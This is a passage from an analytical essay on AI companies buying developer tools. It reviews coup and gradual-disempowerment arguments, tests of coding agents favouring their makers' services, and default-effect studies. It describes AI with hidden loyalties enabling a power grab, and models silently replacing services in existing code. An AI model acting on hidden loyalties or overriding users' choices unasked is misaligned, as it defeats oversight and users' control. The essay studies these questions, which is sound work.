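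The theorem doesn't carry over easily to coding agents' choices of software. Its effect depends on scarcity, because an applicant hired by one firm is no longer available to the other. Thousands of programs can use the same database, so if an agent recommends the best one to everyone, nobody has to settle for a worse one. The theorem applies more directly to employers who screen programmers with the same AI model. For software, the older worry about faults that occur everywhere at once is more relevant.

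A fault in uv would affect the same programmers whether OpenAI or Astral owned it, so ownership isn't what makes failures shared. A fork helps less against such faults than against a demanding supplier, because it starts with the same faults as the original. Competition helps more than a fork does, if customers actually divide their work among different products.

Buying a tool could still increase the risk if it led more people to use one company's products at every stage of their work. If an agent makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 tasks, a reviewer that misses one error in ten leaves 5 in place. Another AI system from the same maker that tends to overlook the same things might miss six in ten and leave 30. Ruff is much less likely to have this problem, because it checks code against fixed rules and doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

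### Seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider whether a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country illegally. In outline, they argue:

1. Anyone who seizes a state has needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. A few leaders might control such AI, because it is loyal to them, because it has a hidden loyalty to them, or because nobody else has anything as capable.
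4. A small group could therefore seize power without much support.

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at the tasks that matter most for taking power. It doesn't depend on any existing company planning to take power.

Control of widely used software could help concentrate power because users trust the software. Companies and public bodies give developer tools access to important systems, and few read every line of each update. Whoever controls such a tool therefore has access to systems inside many organizations that would never knowingly support that person. A coding agent with a hidden loyalty would raise a similar concern, since other people rely on the software it writes.

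Outsiders have some protection because anyone can inspect the code of Bun or uv. This makes a hidden change riskier for an owner, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice. Reading a tool's code also reveals little about the AI model that a programmer uses with it. A fork gives people a way to leave, but only once they have found a problem.

Step 3 also depends on how far ahead one group can get. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a group that tried to seize power would face opponents with similar tools. The count of eight leading developers supports their view for models on sale, but it is weak evidence about models that a company keeps to itself. The OECD also warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large firms. Even a brief lead might be enough for a coup, though it would hardly matter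 in a market where customers can wait a few months for a rival to catch up.

A different objection applies to step 2. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If governing always requires many people, some of them can refuse. But a group could do great damage without removing everyone, for example if it no longer needed the particular officials who would have stopped it.

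State power over companies is only partly reassuring, because Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among those who might attempt a coup. A government strong enough to take control of an AI company could prevent its managers from abusing their position, or could abuse that position itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose safeguards that include independent checks for hidden loyalties and access to powerful systems for several institutions. Owning a developer tool could give a company another source of influence, but the argument depends mainly on who controls the advanced AI.

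### Slow loss of influence

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to workers.

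If AI replaces most of that work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because people with less income have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change can also make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

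They distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

The argument relies heavily on competition. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose to one that leaves decisions to AI, so even managers who prefer oversight will give it up. A law that applied to every competitor could remove that disadvantage. For example, if every company had to have a person approve changes to payment software, none would lose business by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies with growing economic power will oppose such laws and influence public opinion against them. The outcome would then depend on a political contest, and this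 reply supports only the weaker claim that people could lose it, not that they will.

Rivalry among AI companies limits any one supplier's bargaining power, but it makes this problem harder to solve. Eight companies competing to sell cheaper and more capable agents put more pressure on businesses to delegate than one expensive monopolist would. Open-weight models have a similar effect because they make it hard for anyone to slow delegation by restricting supply.

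*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long halt would give institutions time to recover, but none has happened since Kulveit and colleagues wrote their account in January 2025. The OECD found that better models kept arriving at lower prices through April 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI capabilities will continue to improve quickly, but expect institutions to set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Such delays give people time to respond to a loss of influence, but don't ensure that they will. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform existing institutions and make society more resilient. In the drug example, they would look for ways to speed up testing, while Kulveit and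 colleagues would want to know whether people were still in charge of the faster process.

When a coding agent chooses a payment service for the tennis club, it makes the kind of small decision that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The choice passes from the programmer to the agent no matter who owns the agent's tools, so giving Bun to a charity wouldn't return the decision to her. The agent's owner can, however, decide how often the agent stops to ask for approval and whether it explains the alternatives.

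Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace. If fewer people learn to maintain programming tools, fewer will be able to run a fork without an AI company's help. Agents could make forks much easier to maintain, but the people running them would then depend on whoever supplied the agents.

### How much developer tools add

An AI company's power comes mainly from its models and its access to computing capacity. Anthropic could sell Bun and still have Claude, but without computing capacity it could not serve Claude, even if it kept Bun. Developer tools are also easier to replace than most of what an AI company needs. The first three rows of the table use the OECD's figures.

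| What a customer depends on | Number of suppliers | What makes leaving easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market in 2023 | New designs take years and large investments |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the market in 2023 | Customers have to move their systems |
| AI models | Eight developers led on quality for price in April 2026 | Customers can switch to rivals or open-weight models |
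| Open-source tools such as Bun and uv | One owner for each tool | Users can keep old versions, fork the tool or use another |
| Hosted tools such as Pierre's code host | One owner for each service | Customers have to move their data, and can't fork the service |

Tools could still strengthen a company that already has a good model. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that leading AI companies had an incentive to dominate the "open-source ecosystem", which for them included shared projects, collaborative tools and code hosts. A company that did so might attract talented engineers, build a loyal group of users and influence the direction of the industry. These advantages are less secure than control of chips because they last only as long as people want to work with the company.

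Data from tools probably adds less. Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of improvements in AI models, and cite research showing that smaller rivals can catch up if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last. Improvements to Bun or uv might help their owners' engineers build the next model faster, but rivals can download the same improvements.

A tool may matter more when it makes rival models easy to reach. Korinek and Vipra suggest that services offering several companies' models for one fee could make customers less likely to stay with the supplier they know. Cursor comes close to this, since its users can choose among models from different companies. When SpaceX bought Cursor, one of those suppliers gained control of a product that helps customers compare them. SpaceX has a reason to keep offering Claude and Gemini, since some customers would leave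 without them, but it also has a reason to make Grok the easiest choice. OpenAI is in a similar position with Codex, although outsiders could fork Codex to restore any rival models OpenAI removed.

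## Controlled tests of what AI coding agents choose

A company that makes a coding agent might spread its other products through the agent's choices, even without a menu or contract that favors them. Researchers can test for this by giving several AI models the same programming task and recording which products each one uses. Most tests so far concern whether owning a model helps a company spread its tools and services. They provide less evidence on whether owning a tool helps a company spread its model.

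### Provider preference

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured provider preference, a model's tendency to pick its maker's own products more often than unaffiliated models do. They call it vertical integration bias. Their test, VIBench, has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service that several companies sell. In one, the program has to store photos online and could use Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or IBM. Others involve translating text, protecting passwords or calling a language model.

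Ten of the models come from companies with services in the test: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI. Catal and colleagues count Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. Three more models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, are controls because their makers have no known tie to any of these services.

Each scenario has four tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, unfinished code to complete, and a request with a list of suitable services in random order. All 13 models answered every version five times, for a total of 15,600 direct answers. Ten also ran as agents in OpenCode, an independent program. In 2,000 runs, these agents wrote ten-file projects in which four files matched the direct tasks.

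The basic measure is:

provider preference = model's rate of using its maker's services − controls' average rate of using the same services

Catal and colleagues calculate this for each scenario and then average the results. An answer that uses two companies' services counts as half for each.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its direct answers. DeepSeek's model did so in 32.0%, Mistral's in 33.7% and xAI's in 18.9%, so the controls' average was 28.2%:

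47.0 − 28.2 = 18.8 percentage points

When it worked as an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of the matching files, while the controls averaged 32.2%:

71.4 − 32.2 = 39.2 percentage points

Without the subtraction, Google's general popularity would look like favouritism. The other results vary widely:

| Model | Services counted as its maker's | Direct answers (points) | As an agent (points) |
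|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI and Microsoft | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
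| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | – |

Six of the ten models, including at least one from each company, showed a clear preference in direct answers. All seven models that also worked as agents showed a clear preference in their agent work. The direct-answer results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus are too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

Two models, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the opposite pattern in direct answers. Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services in 11.8% of its answers and Google's in 44.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative result is less certain because it ranges from −10.0 to +4.8 points depending on which of the three controls are included. Gemini 2.5 Flash stays above +13 points with any combination. A company-wide decision to favour Google's services wouldn't easily explain such different results from two Google models.

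### Why the agents' figures are higher

Part of the rise from 18.8 to 39.2 points comes from the mix of prompts. With a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference rose only from 30.9 points in direct answers to 39.3 as an agent. When the prompt listed suitable services, it rose from −3.5 to 39.1. The list therefore removed the model's preference in direct answers but made almost no difference when it worked as an agent.

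The measured preference of OpenAI's models increased because the controls used OpenAI's and Microsoft's services less often as agents. The controls' average fell from 27.2% to 19.9%, while GPT-5.4's rate fell only slightly, from 27.7% of direct answers to 26.8% of the files it wrote as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro, by contrast, used their makers' services much more often as agents.

Catal and colleagues also tested whether the models behaved differently only because they could see all ten tasks at once. They asked three models to write the same ten files in a single response, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43.2% of the matching files, compared with 79.0% when it worked as an agent on the same plain request. Nova Pro used Amazon in 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent, while GPT-5.4 Mini changed little. Something about working in steps seems to affect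 some models' choices, but the test doesn't show what it is.

The large preferences also appeared in a second agent program, the OpenAI Agents SDK, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 37.2 points and Nova Pro's was 22.9. The small preferences were less consistent, falling to 0.2 points for Granite 4.0 H Small and −0.9 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The order of the list mattered as much as anything about the models. In a smaller experiment, agents in OpenCode used their makers' services in 67.3% of files when the list put those services first, 30.2% when it put them last, and 0.7% when it left them out. Anyone who writes an agent's instructions, including the owner of an editor or a cloud workspace, could use this effect without changing the model.

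### Persistence into unrelated files

Four of the ten files in each project have little to do with the main task. In one run, Amazon's Nova Pro and two of the controls chose Amazon's service for recording a program's activity. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four of those files, which included a translation and a safety check, while the two controls switched to other companies.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google's share of the four unrelated files was 90.3%. The figure was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro and 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but Qwen picked Alibaba for the first file in only 9 of 198 runs.

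Some of this is ordinary consistency, because a programmer who already has an account with one company may reuse it. Catal and colleagues therefore compared the models with controls that had chosen the same company for the same first file. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the controls. Three other models also stayed with their makers at least 30 percentage points more often than the controls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 2.4 points more often.

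In another check, the researchers chose which company's service the first file used. When it was the service of the model's own maker, the unrelated files used the same company's service 78.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when it was a competitor's. Code already in a project can therefore influence later choices, even against the model's usual preference.

Persistence gives a customer more files to rewrite if they later want to leave Google. Catal and colleagues did not measure this extra work, or how often programmers would have changed the agent's choice before using the code.

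### How far VIBench's results reach

A program identified the services from names in the code. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand and used those labels to correct the program, which then matched 398 of them. A new sample would have been a stricter check. The margins of error account for repeated answers to the same prompt, but they apply only to these 20 scenarios.

VIBench covers cloud services, not runtimes or package managers, and it includes no Anthropic model. Google and Amazon built most of their cloud services themselves, so there is no change of ownership to study. Catal and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of intent. A model could develop an unplanned preference for its maker's services if its training data included more of the maker's documentation than competitors', or if the maker used its own services in the coding exercises that trained the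 model.

A few scenarios are directly relevant to AI adoption because they require the program to call a language model or a related service. If an agent builds its maker's model into the tennis club's booking page, the club becomes the maker's customer for as long as the page runs. VIBench's main figures combine these scenarios with storage, speech and other categories, so they don't show how strong the effect is for AI models alone.

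### Preferences without ownership

Models also strongly favour products that their makers don't own. According to Catal and colleagues, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models can favour particular cloud companies and even replace services in existing code without being asked. Replacement is more troubling than a preference on a new project because it overrides a choice somebody has already made.

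*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reference solutions to 305 tasks didn't use NumPy, a popular library for working with numbers, but the models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks. The prompts told the models to use an outside library, which might have encouraged this, but the results were similar when the researchers relaxed that instruction.

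Twist and colleagues also asked the models to write the initial code for five projects that need high speed or close control of memory, such as a trading platform. Python is a poor choice for these projects, but the models used it in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for such work. This happened without any AI company owning Python or NumPy.

Popularity can also reinforce itself. Gu and colleagues argue in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2026) that models tend to use popular libraries and overlook less popular ones that would work equally well. If agents write more code with a popular library, later models will see more of that code in training and may use the library even more. Ong describes the same loop in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* but has not measured it from start to finish.

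AI companies tend to buy tools that are already popular or growing quickly, so models might pick those tools more and more often whoever owned them. That makes it harder to test whether a purchase changes what models choose.

### Tests of Bun and Statsig

Amplifying's tests of what coding agents choose cover several of the tools that AI companies bought. Amplifying sells tests and advice to toolmakers that want agents to choose their products, so it gains if they believe that agents' choices matter. This is a reason for caution about its broader claims, such as its description of Claude Code as a "gatekeeper". But it publishes its question designs and counts, and it warns repeatedly that the counts don't show why an agent picked a tool.

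*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3. The study covered five projects and produced 1,470 answers. Both agents received the same 60 questions about 12 kinds of tool. The questions named no products, and Ong restored each project to its original state before asking the next question.

Claude Code picked Anthropic's Bun as its main recommendation in 19 of 30 answers (63%), while Codex did so in 4 (13%). Codex picked OpenAI's Statsig in 20 of 75 answers (27%), and Claude Code never did. Both agents could name the other company's tool, since Codex mentioned Bun in 22 of its answers and Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21.

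Amplifying's slides for *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) show that the Bun figures come from a category whose answers also included test tools and package managers. Only 22 of Claude Code's picks and 19 of Codex's were Bun or Node.js. One question asked whether there was "something faster" than the project's current runtime. Claude Code recommended Bun for its speed, but noted that the project's main server would still run on Node.js.

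These results also show what agents recommended, not what they installed. When an agent wrote working code instead of giving advice, Ong counted the answer as custom code, whatever tools the accompanying text mentioned. Twist and colleagues found that the technologies recommended by the older models they tested were a weak guide to what those models used when they wrote code. An agent that recommends Bun in 63% of answers might therefore install it more or less often.

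### How uncertain the Bun gap is

The difference between 63% and 13% is 50 points. If all 30 answers from each agent were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 30 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 30) ≈ 0.21

If the answers were independent, the true gap would probably lie between 29 and 71 points. But they come from five wordings of the question, each asked three times about two projects. An agent asked the same question about the same project will often give the same answer, so the repetition adds little information.

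An earlier Amplifying study gives a rough idea of how much. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, asked about package managers three times under identical conditions. All three answers agreed in 93% of cases, and two of the three agreed in the rest. Any two answers therefore matched about 95% of the time, when random draws from the overall shares would have matched 41% of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9:

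(0.95 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.9

With three repeats, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, so the 30 answers contain about as much information as 11 independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 35 points, and the plausible range for the gap becomes 15 to 85 points.

Even this range may be too narrow, because an agent may answer the same way in both projects and there are only five wordings. Each wording supplied 6 of the 30 answers, so it could account for at most 20 points of the gap. Claude Code must therefore have chosen Bun more often than Codex did on at least three of the five wordings. If the agents had the same preferences, the difference would go in the same direction on all five wordings by chance one time in 16. The gap is probably real for questions like these, but its size is uncertain.

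The Statsig result comes from more projects and is unlikely to be a quirk of one question. Each combination of wording and project supplied only three answers, so the 20 Statsig picks must have come from at least seven of the 25 combinations.

Large gaps also appeared for tools that neither company owns:

| Tool | Purpose | Claude Code | Codex | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun (Anthropic) | Running JavaScript | 63% | 13% | 50 |
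| Cloudflare Workers | Running code close to users | 9% | 49% | 40 |
| Twilio | Text messages | 59% | 25% | 34 |
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Feature flags | 0% | 27% | 27 |
| OneSignal | Notifications | 0% | 21% | 21 |
| Typesense | Search | 0% | 19% | 19 |

Cloudflare is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI's own app-building platform runs on it, but ownership can't explain the gaps for Twilio, OneSignal and Typesense. Two models trained on different data and exercises will make different choices about many products, and a few of those products will happen to belong to one of the models' makers. Bun's gap is worth following up because it is the largest in the study, but Statsig's is smaller than Twilio's.

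### Claude models before and after the Bun purchase

The February study points to a weaker preference for Bun. Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code with three models and asked it which package manager to use in JavaScript projects. It picked pnpm, which is independent, in 76 of 135 answers (56%) and Bun in 27 (20%).

Both studies tested Opus 4.6, so the difference between 20% and 63% can't come from a change of model. The questions were different, and Bun has different competitors as a package manager than as a runtime. An agent that favoured Anthropic's tools wherever it could would have recommended Bun in the package-manager test, but Opus 4.6 usually recommended pnpm.

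The study also allows a rough comparison across the December 2025 purchase. Amplifying's *bun*, a page of results for that tool, gives Bun's share for each model. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Fable Actually Chooses*, give the dates when the models' training data ended and add results for a newer model, Fable 5:

| Claude model | Release | Training data ends | Picked Bun as package manager |
|---|---|---|---|
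| Sonnet 4.5 | Before the purchase | August 2025 | 20% |
| Opus 4.5 | Before the purchase | August 2025 | 20% |
| Opus 4.6 | After the purchase | August 2025 | 20% |
| Fable 5 | After the purchase | January 2026 | At most 33% |

Bun's share was the same in the first model released after the purchase as in the two before it. In each of the two web projects, every model picked Bun in 3 answers out of 15. This would happen if one of the five wordings always led to Bun and the others never did. If so, a moderate change in preference could leave Bun's share the same.

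Opus 4.6's training data also ended before the sale, so it could not have learned from what people wrote about Bun afterwards. Anthropic could still have changed the model's preferences in later training, but the package-manager test gives no sign that it did. The "before" period is not free of influence either, because Claude Code had adopted Bun in July 2025.

Fable 5, whose data runs about a month past the announcement, picked pnpm in 30 of 45 answers. Bun and all other package managers together got at most 15. These counts don't show whether the model's preference for Bun rose, fell or stayed the same, but pnpm remained well ahead.

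Preferences for other tools changed far more between these models. When Claude Code chose software to connect a web project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, a newer rival. The two models' training data ended in the same month, so newer data alone doesn't obviously explain the switch. If Bun's share had jumped by the same amount, many people would have attributed the change to the purchase.

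### Astral's tools on the day of the announcement

*The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when OpenAI announced the Astral deal in March 2026. The two agents gave 630 answers about seven kinds of Python tool in three projects. Of Astral's tools, Ruff made up 49% of Claude Code's picks and 45% of Codex's, and uv made up 28% for each. Codex was therefore no more likely than Claude Code to choose the tools that OpenAI had agreed to buy.

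This provides a head-to-head baseline from before the sale, and nobody collected one for Bun. It doesn't show that ownership has no effect, because the sale hadn't closed and both models already existed.

A tool's popularity can also hide a preference for it. The two agents together picked Ruff in 100% of answers about finding suspicious code and 93% of answers about formatting, so even if OpenAI wanted Codex to favor Ruff, there would be little room for an increase. Astral's type checker, ty, has more room to gain. When Ong and Vikati asked for the best Python type checker, both agents recommended Microsoft's Pyright in the published answers, and Codex described ty as promising but still in beta. If ownership affects Codex's choices, the effect should be easier to detect with ty than with Ruff.

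### Newer models and other explanations

Fable 5's most common choice was to write custom code rather than use an outside product. It did so in 21.4% of its picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. For feature flags, the share was 71%. Statsig's owner gains nothing when an agent writes its own small feature-flag system, so more capable models could make coding agents less effective at spreading a company's tools. They could also make agents' choices more important for products that are hard to rebuild. Fable 5 chose the payment company Stripe every time it named a main payment tool.

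When asked about feature-flag services, another recent model, Opus 4.8, chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and OpenAI's Statsig once. One pick in nine is weak evidence, but it shows that Claude models don't exclude Statsig altogether, even though they never picked it in March.

One of Amplifying's later studies covers Dots, an OpenAI agent that builds apps. Dots uses OpenAI's own platform by default instead of separate services from other companies. Bundling a platform steers adoption more directly than a model's tendency to pick certain tools, because the choice is built into the product. A company can also do this without having bought a developer tool.

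Ong thinks training data has the greatest influence on what agents choose. According to Ong, the instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI give their coding agents name no preferred frameworks, and Claude Code's instructions tell it to follow the existing project. This makes a written instruction to recommend Bun less likely, but it doesn't show whether a company trained preferences into the model.

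The software already installed on an agent's computer can also affect its choices. OpenAI's cloud workspace for Codex comes with Node.js, Bun, uv and Ruff, so the agent can use any of them without risking a failed download. Ong hasn't tested how much this matters. Programmers can override such influences by naming a tool in an instruction file that the agent reads, but only if they have a preference and remember to include it.

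### A test that could separate ownership from popularity

A better test would compare how the owner's models and a rival's change after a purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Codex picks ty in 5% of answers before the Astral sale and 35% with a later model, while Claude Code goes from 5% to 20%. Codex's extra increase is 15 points:

(35 − 5) − (20 − 5) = 15

Those 15 points might still reflect a general change at OpenAI, such as training that makes its models readier to recommend new tools. Researchers could check this with a similar type checker that neither company bought. If Codex also moved toward that tool by 6 points more than Claude Code did, only 9 points would be left for ownership:

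15 − 6 = 9

The later models would need training data from well after the sale, and the two companies' data should end at about the same time. Otherwise, one model's training data may include more about the tool's recent versions.

Researchers should also run each model in both its maker's agent and an independent one such as OpenCode. If Codex recommended ty but the same OpenAI model didn't in OpenCode, the cause would probably be Codex's instructions or installed software. If the preference appeared in both, it would come from the model. Researchers should record what the agents install as well as what they recommend.

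The number of different tasks matters more than the number of times each is repeated. For percentages like those in the Bun test, a margin of error of 10 points would require about 270 independently worded tasks for each of the four models, and repeating five wordings hundreds of times would not be enough.

Some of the data for such a test may already exist. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a study in which Armature, a growth-marketing company, ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor and published 5,292 of them. Armature had spent several months on the work, and Pinggy's account appeared three weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, so many of the sessions probably predate the sale and could serve as a baseline for Cursor.

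This design would miss steering that works by improving the tool. If OpenAI's money made ty much better, Claude Code might also recommend it more often, and the subtraction would remove that increase even though the purchase had caused it. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare ty's progress with that of similar tools whose ownership had not changed.

Testing whether a tool spreads its owner's model requires a different experiment. Researchers could prepare two copies of a project, one that runs on Bun and one on Node.js, and ask an unaffiliated agent to add a chat feature to each. If the agent chose Claude more often in the Bun copy, the tool itself would be influencing the choice. Researchers could then repeat the test with a Bun starter project that already calls Claude. VIBench's experiment with supplied code suggests that this call would have a larger effect than Bun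 alone, since models often kept using the service in the first file.

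## Field experiments on defaults in other markets

Tests of coding agents show what the agents offer programmers, but not how often programmers keep it. Economists have studied how people respond to defaults in search engines, browsers and phone apps. In those markets, too, one company may own both the product people start with and one of the options it presents.

### Paying people to try Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on why Google has about 90% of the web search market. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American adults who used Google's Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a desktop or laptop computer. Chrome's default search engine is Google, and Edge's is Microsoft's Bing. A browser extension recorded each person's searches for two months, and 1,461 people kept it installed to the end. About 96% of them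 used Google at the start.

The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups. The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks. An active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted and got help setting it as their default. A third group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they also had to choose. The last group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days and got no reminder to switch back.

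| Group | Bing's share while payments lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 1% |
| Active choice | – | 2.5% |
| Paid for two weeks, then chose | 60% | 22% |
| Paid for two days, no reminder | 73% | 40% |

Asking Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference, since only 1.2% picked Bing. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the people who switched to Bing because they were paid to use it for two weeks, 33% kept it when they could freely return to Google.

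The two-day group's use of Bing fell for about four weeks and then levelled off. In an exit survey, 42% of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it. This group's final Bing share was higher partly because more people accepted the shorter offer. But even among those who accepted, Bing's share after two months was 46%, compared with 35% for people who had completed the two weeks and then made a choice.

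### Inattention, habit and quality

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model in which people leave a default only if they notice they have a choice and expect the alternative to be worth the effort of switching. They estimated that this effort is equivalent to less than one cent per two weeks, but that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, with a 95% range of 20% to 41%.

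The model also predicts what would happen if Chrome's default were Bing. Bing would keep the 34% who never reconsider, plus the 18% of everyone else who would prefer it after trying it:

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18 ≈ 0.46

Bing's share among Chrome users would therefore rise from about 1% to 46%. The average loss across all desktop users would be the equivalent of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing out of inattention.

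The researchers removed each obstacle from the model in turn to see why Google leads. Google starts with 88.9% of US desktop searches made on Google or Bing. It would still have 75.8% if everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were, so most of its lead reflects people's preferences. The obstacles account for the other 13.1 points. Correcting people's beliefs about quality alone removes 9.2 points. Removing only inattention and switching costs adds 0.2 points to Google's share, because some Edge users would leave Bing. The remaining 4.1 points disappear only when both changes happen together, since people have to know they would like Bing and notice that they can switch.

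The experiment can't fully separate habit from learning about quality. Among people who chose to keep Bing after two weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). The predicted market shares are almost the same under either explanation.

In another part of the experiment, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If programmers reacted as weakly to a slightly worse product, the owner of a developer tool would gain few customers by making a rival's model work badly in it.

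### Choice screens on phones

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of giving them a preset one. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares three attempts by regulators to weaken Google's position on Android phones. From March 2020, people in the European Economic Area (EEA) saw a choice screen when setting up a new phone. Russia's screen, introduced in 2017, also reached phones already in use, and offered only Google and two Russian companies, Yandex and Mail.ru. In Turkey, which had no choice screen, the regulator made Google let phone makers preset a different search engine.

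The table gives Google's average share of mobile searches in the 18 months before and after each change, using figures from the 2023 draft by Decarolis and colleagues. The last column shows how Google's share changed in other European countries over the same period.

| Place | Before | After | Change (points) | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 |
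| Russia | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 |
| Turkey | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 |

The 2025 version, which uses a fuller statistical comparison, estimates the effect at less than 1 point in the EEA and more than 10 in Russia and Turkey. Yandex gained most of what Google lost. It already had 31% of Russian mobile searches, so Russians were choosing between two companies they knew well. In Turkey it had less than 3% before the change. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, attributes much of its growth there to Huawei, which made Yandex the default on its phones. The Turkish result therefore measures the effect of changing a default rather than asking people to choose, as was done in the EEA.

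The EU's Digital Markets Act has required large platforms to show choice screens for browsers and search engines since March 2024. Vasquez Duque compared EU countries with other rich countries and found that the law reduced Google's share of mobile searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.80 points.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, found an apparently much larger effect on Firefox, a smaller browser. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple's phones and tablets than it would have had otherwise, and 12% more on Android. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data.

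The two studies are compatible because a small product can double its users without taking much from the leader. If Firefox had a hypothetical 0.4% of a market, a 113% rise would add less than half a percentage point. Vasquez Duque's data also end in early 2025, before the months when Akesson and colleagues found the largest gains.

Much of the difference between Apple and Android probably arises because Apple showed the screen to people who already had a phone, while Google showed it mainly on new phones. Akesson and colleagues estimate that among Android users who did see a screen, Firefox use rose by roughly 33% to 68%. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people have picked Firefox on these screens more than six million times. A menu listing independent coding agents could likewise matter a great deal to a small company, even if it hardly changed Claude Code's or Codex's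 share.

### Platform owners that compete with their developers

A platform's owner can also launch a product that competes with the ones other companies have built for the platform. Makers of coding agents face a similar situation when they build on Bun, whose owner sells a competing agent, Claude Code.

A platform owner's entry into a market can benefit its rivals there. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) studied 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps that the launch didn't affect, so a 10% chance of a major update in a given month would rise to about 11%. The researchers attribute this to the attention Google brought to photography apps, which helped larger developers with more varied products the most.

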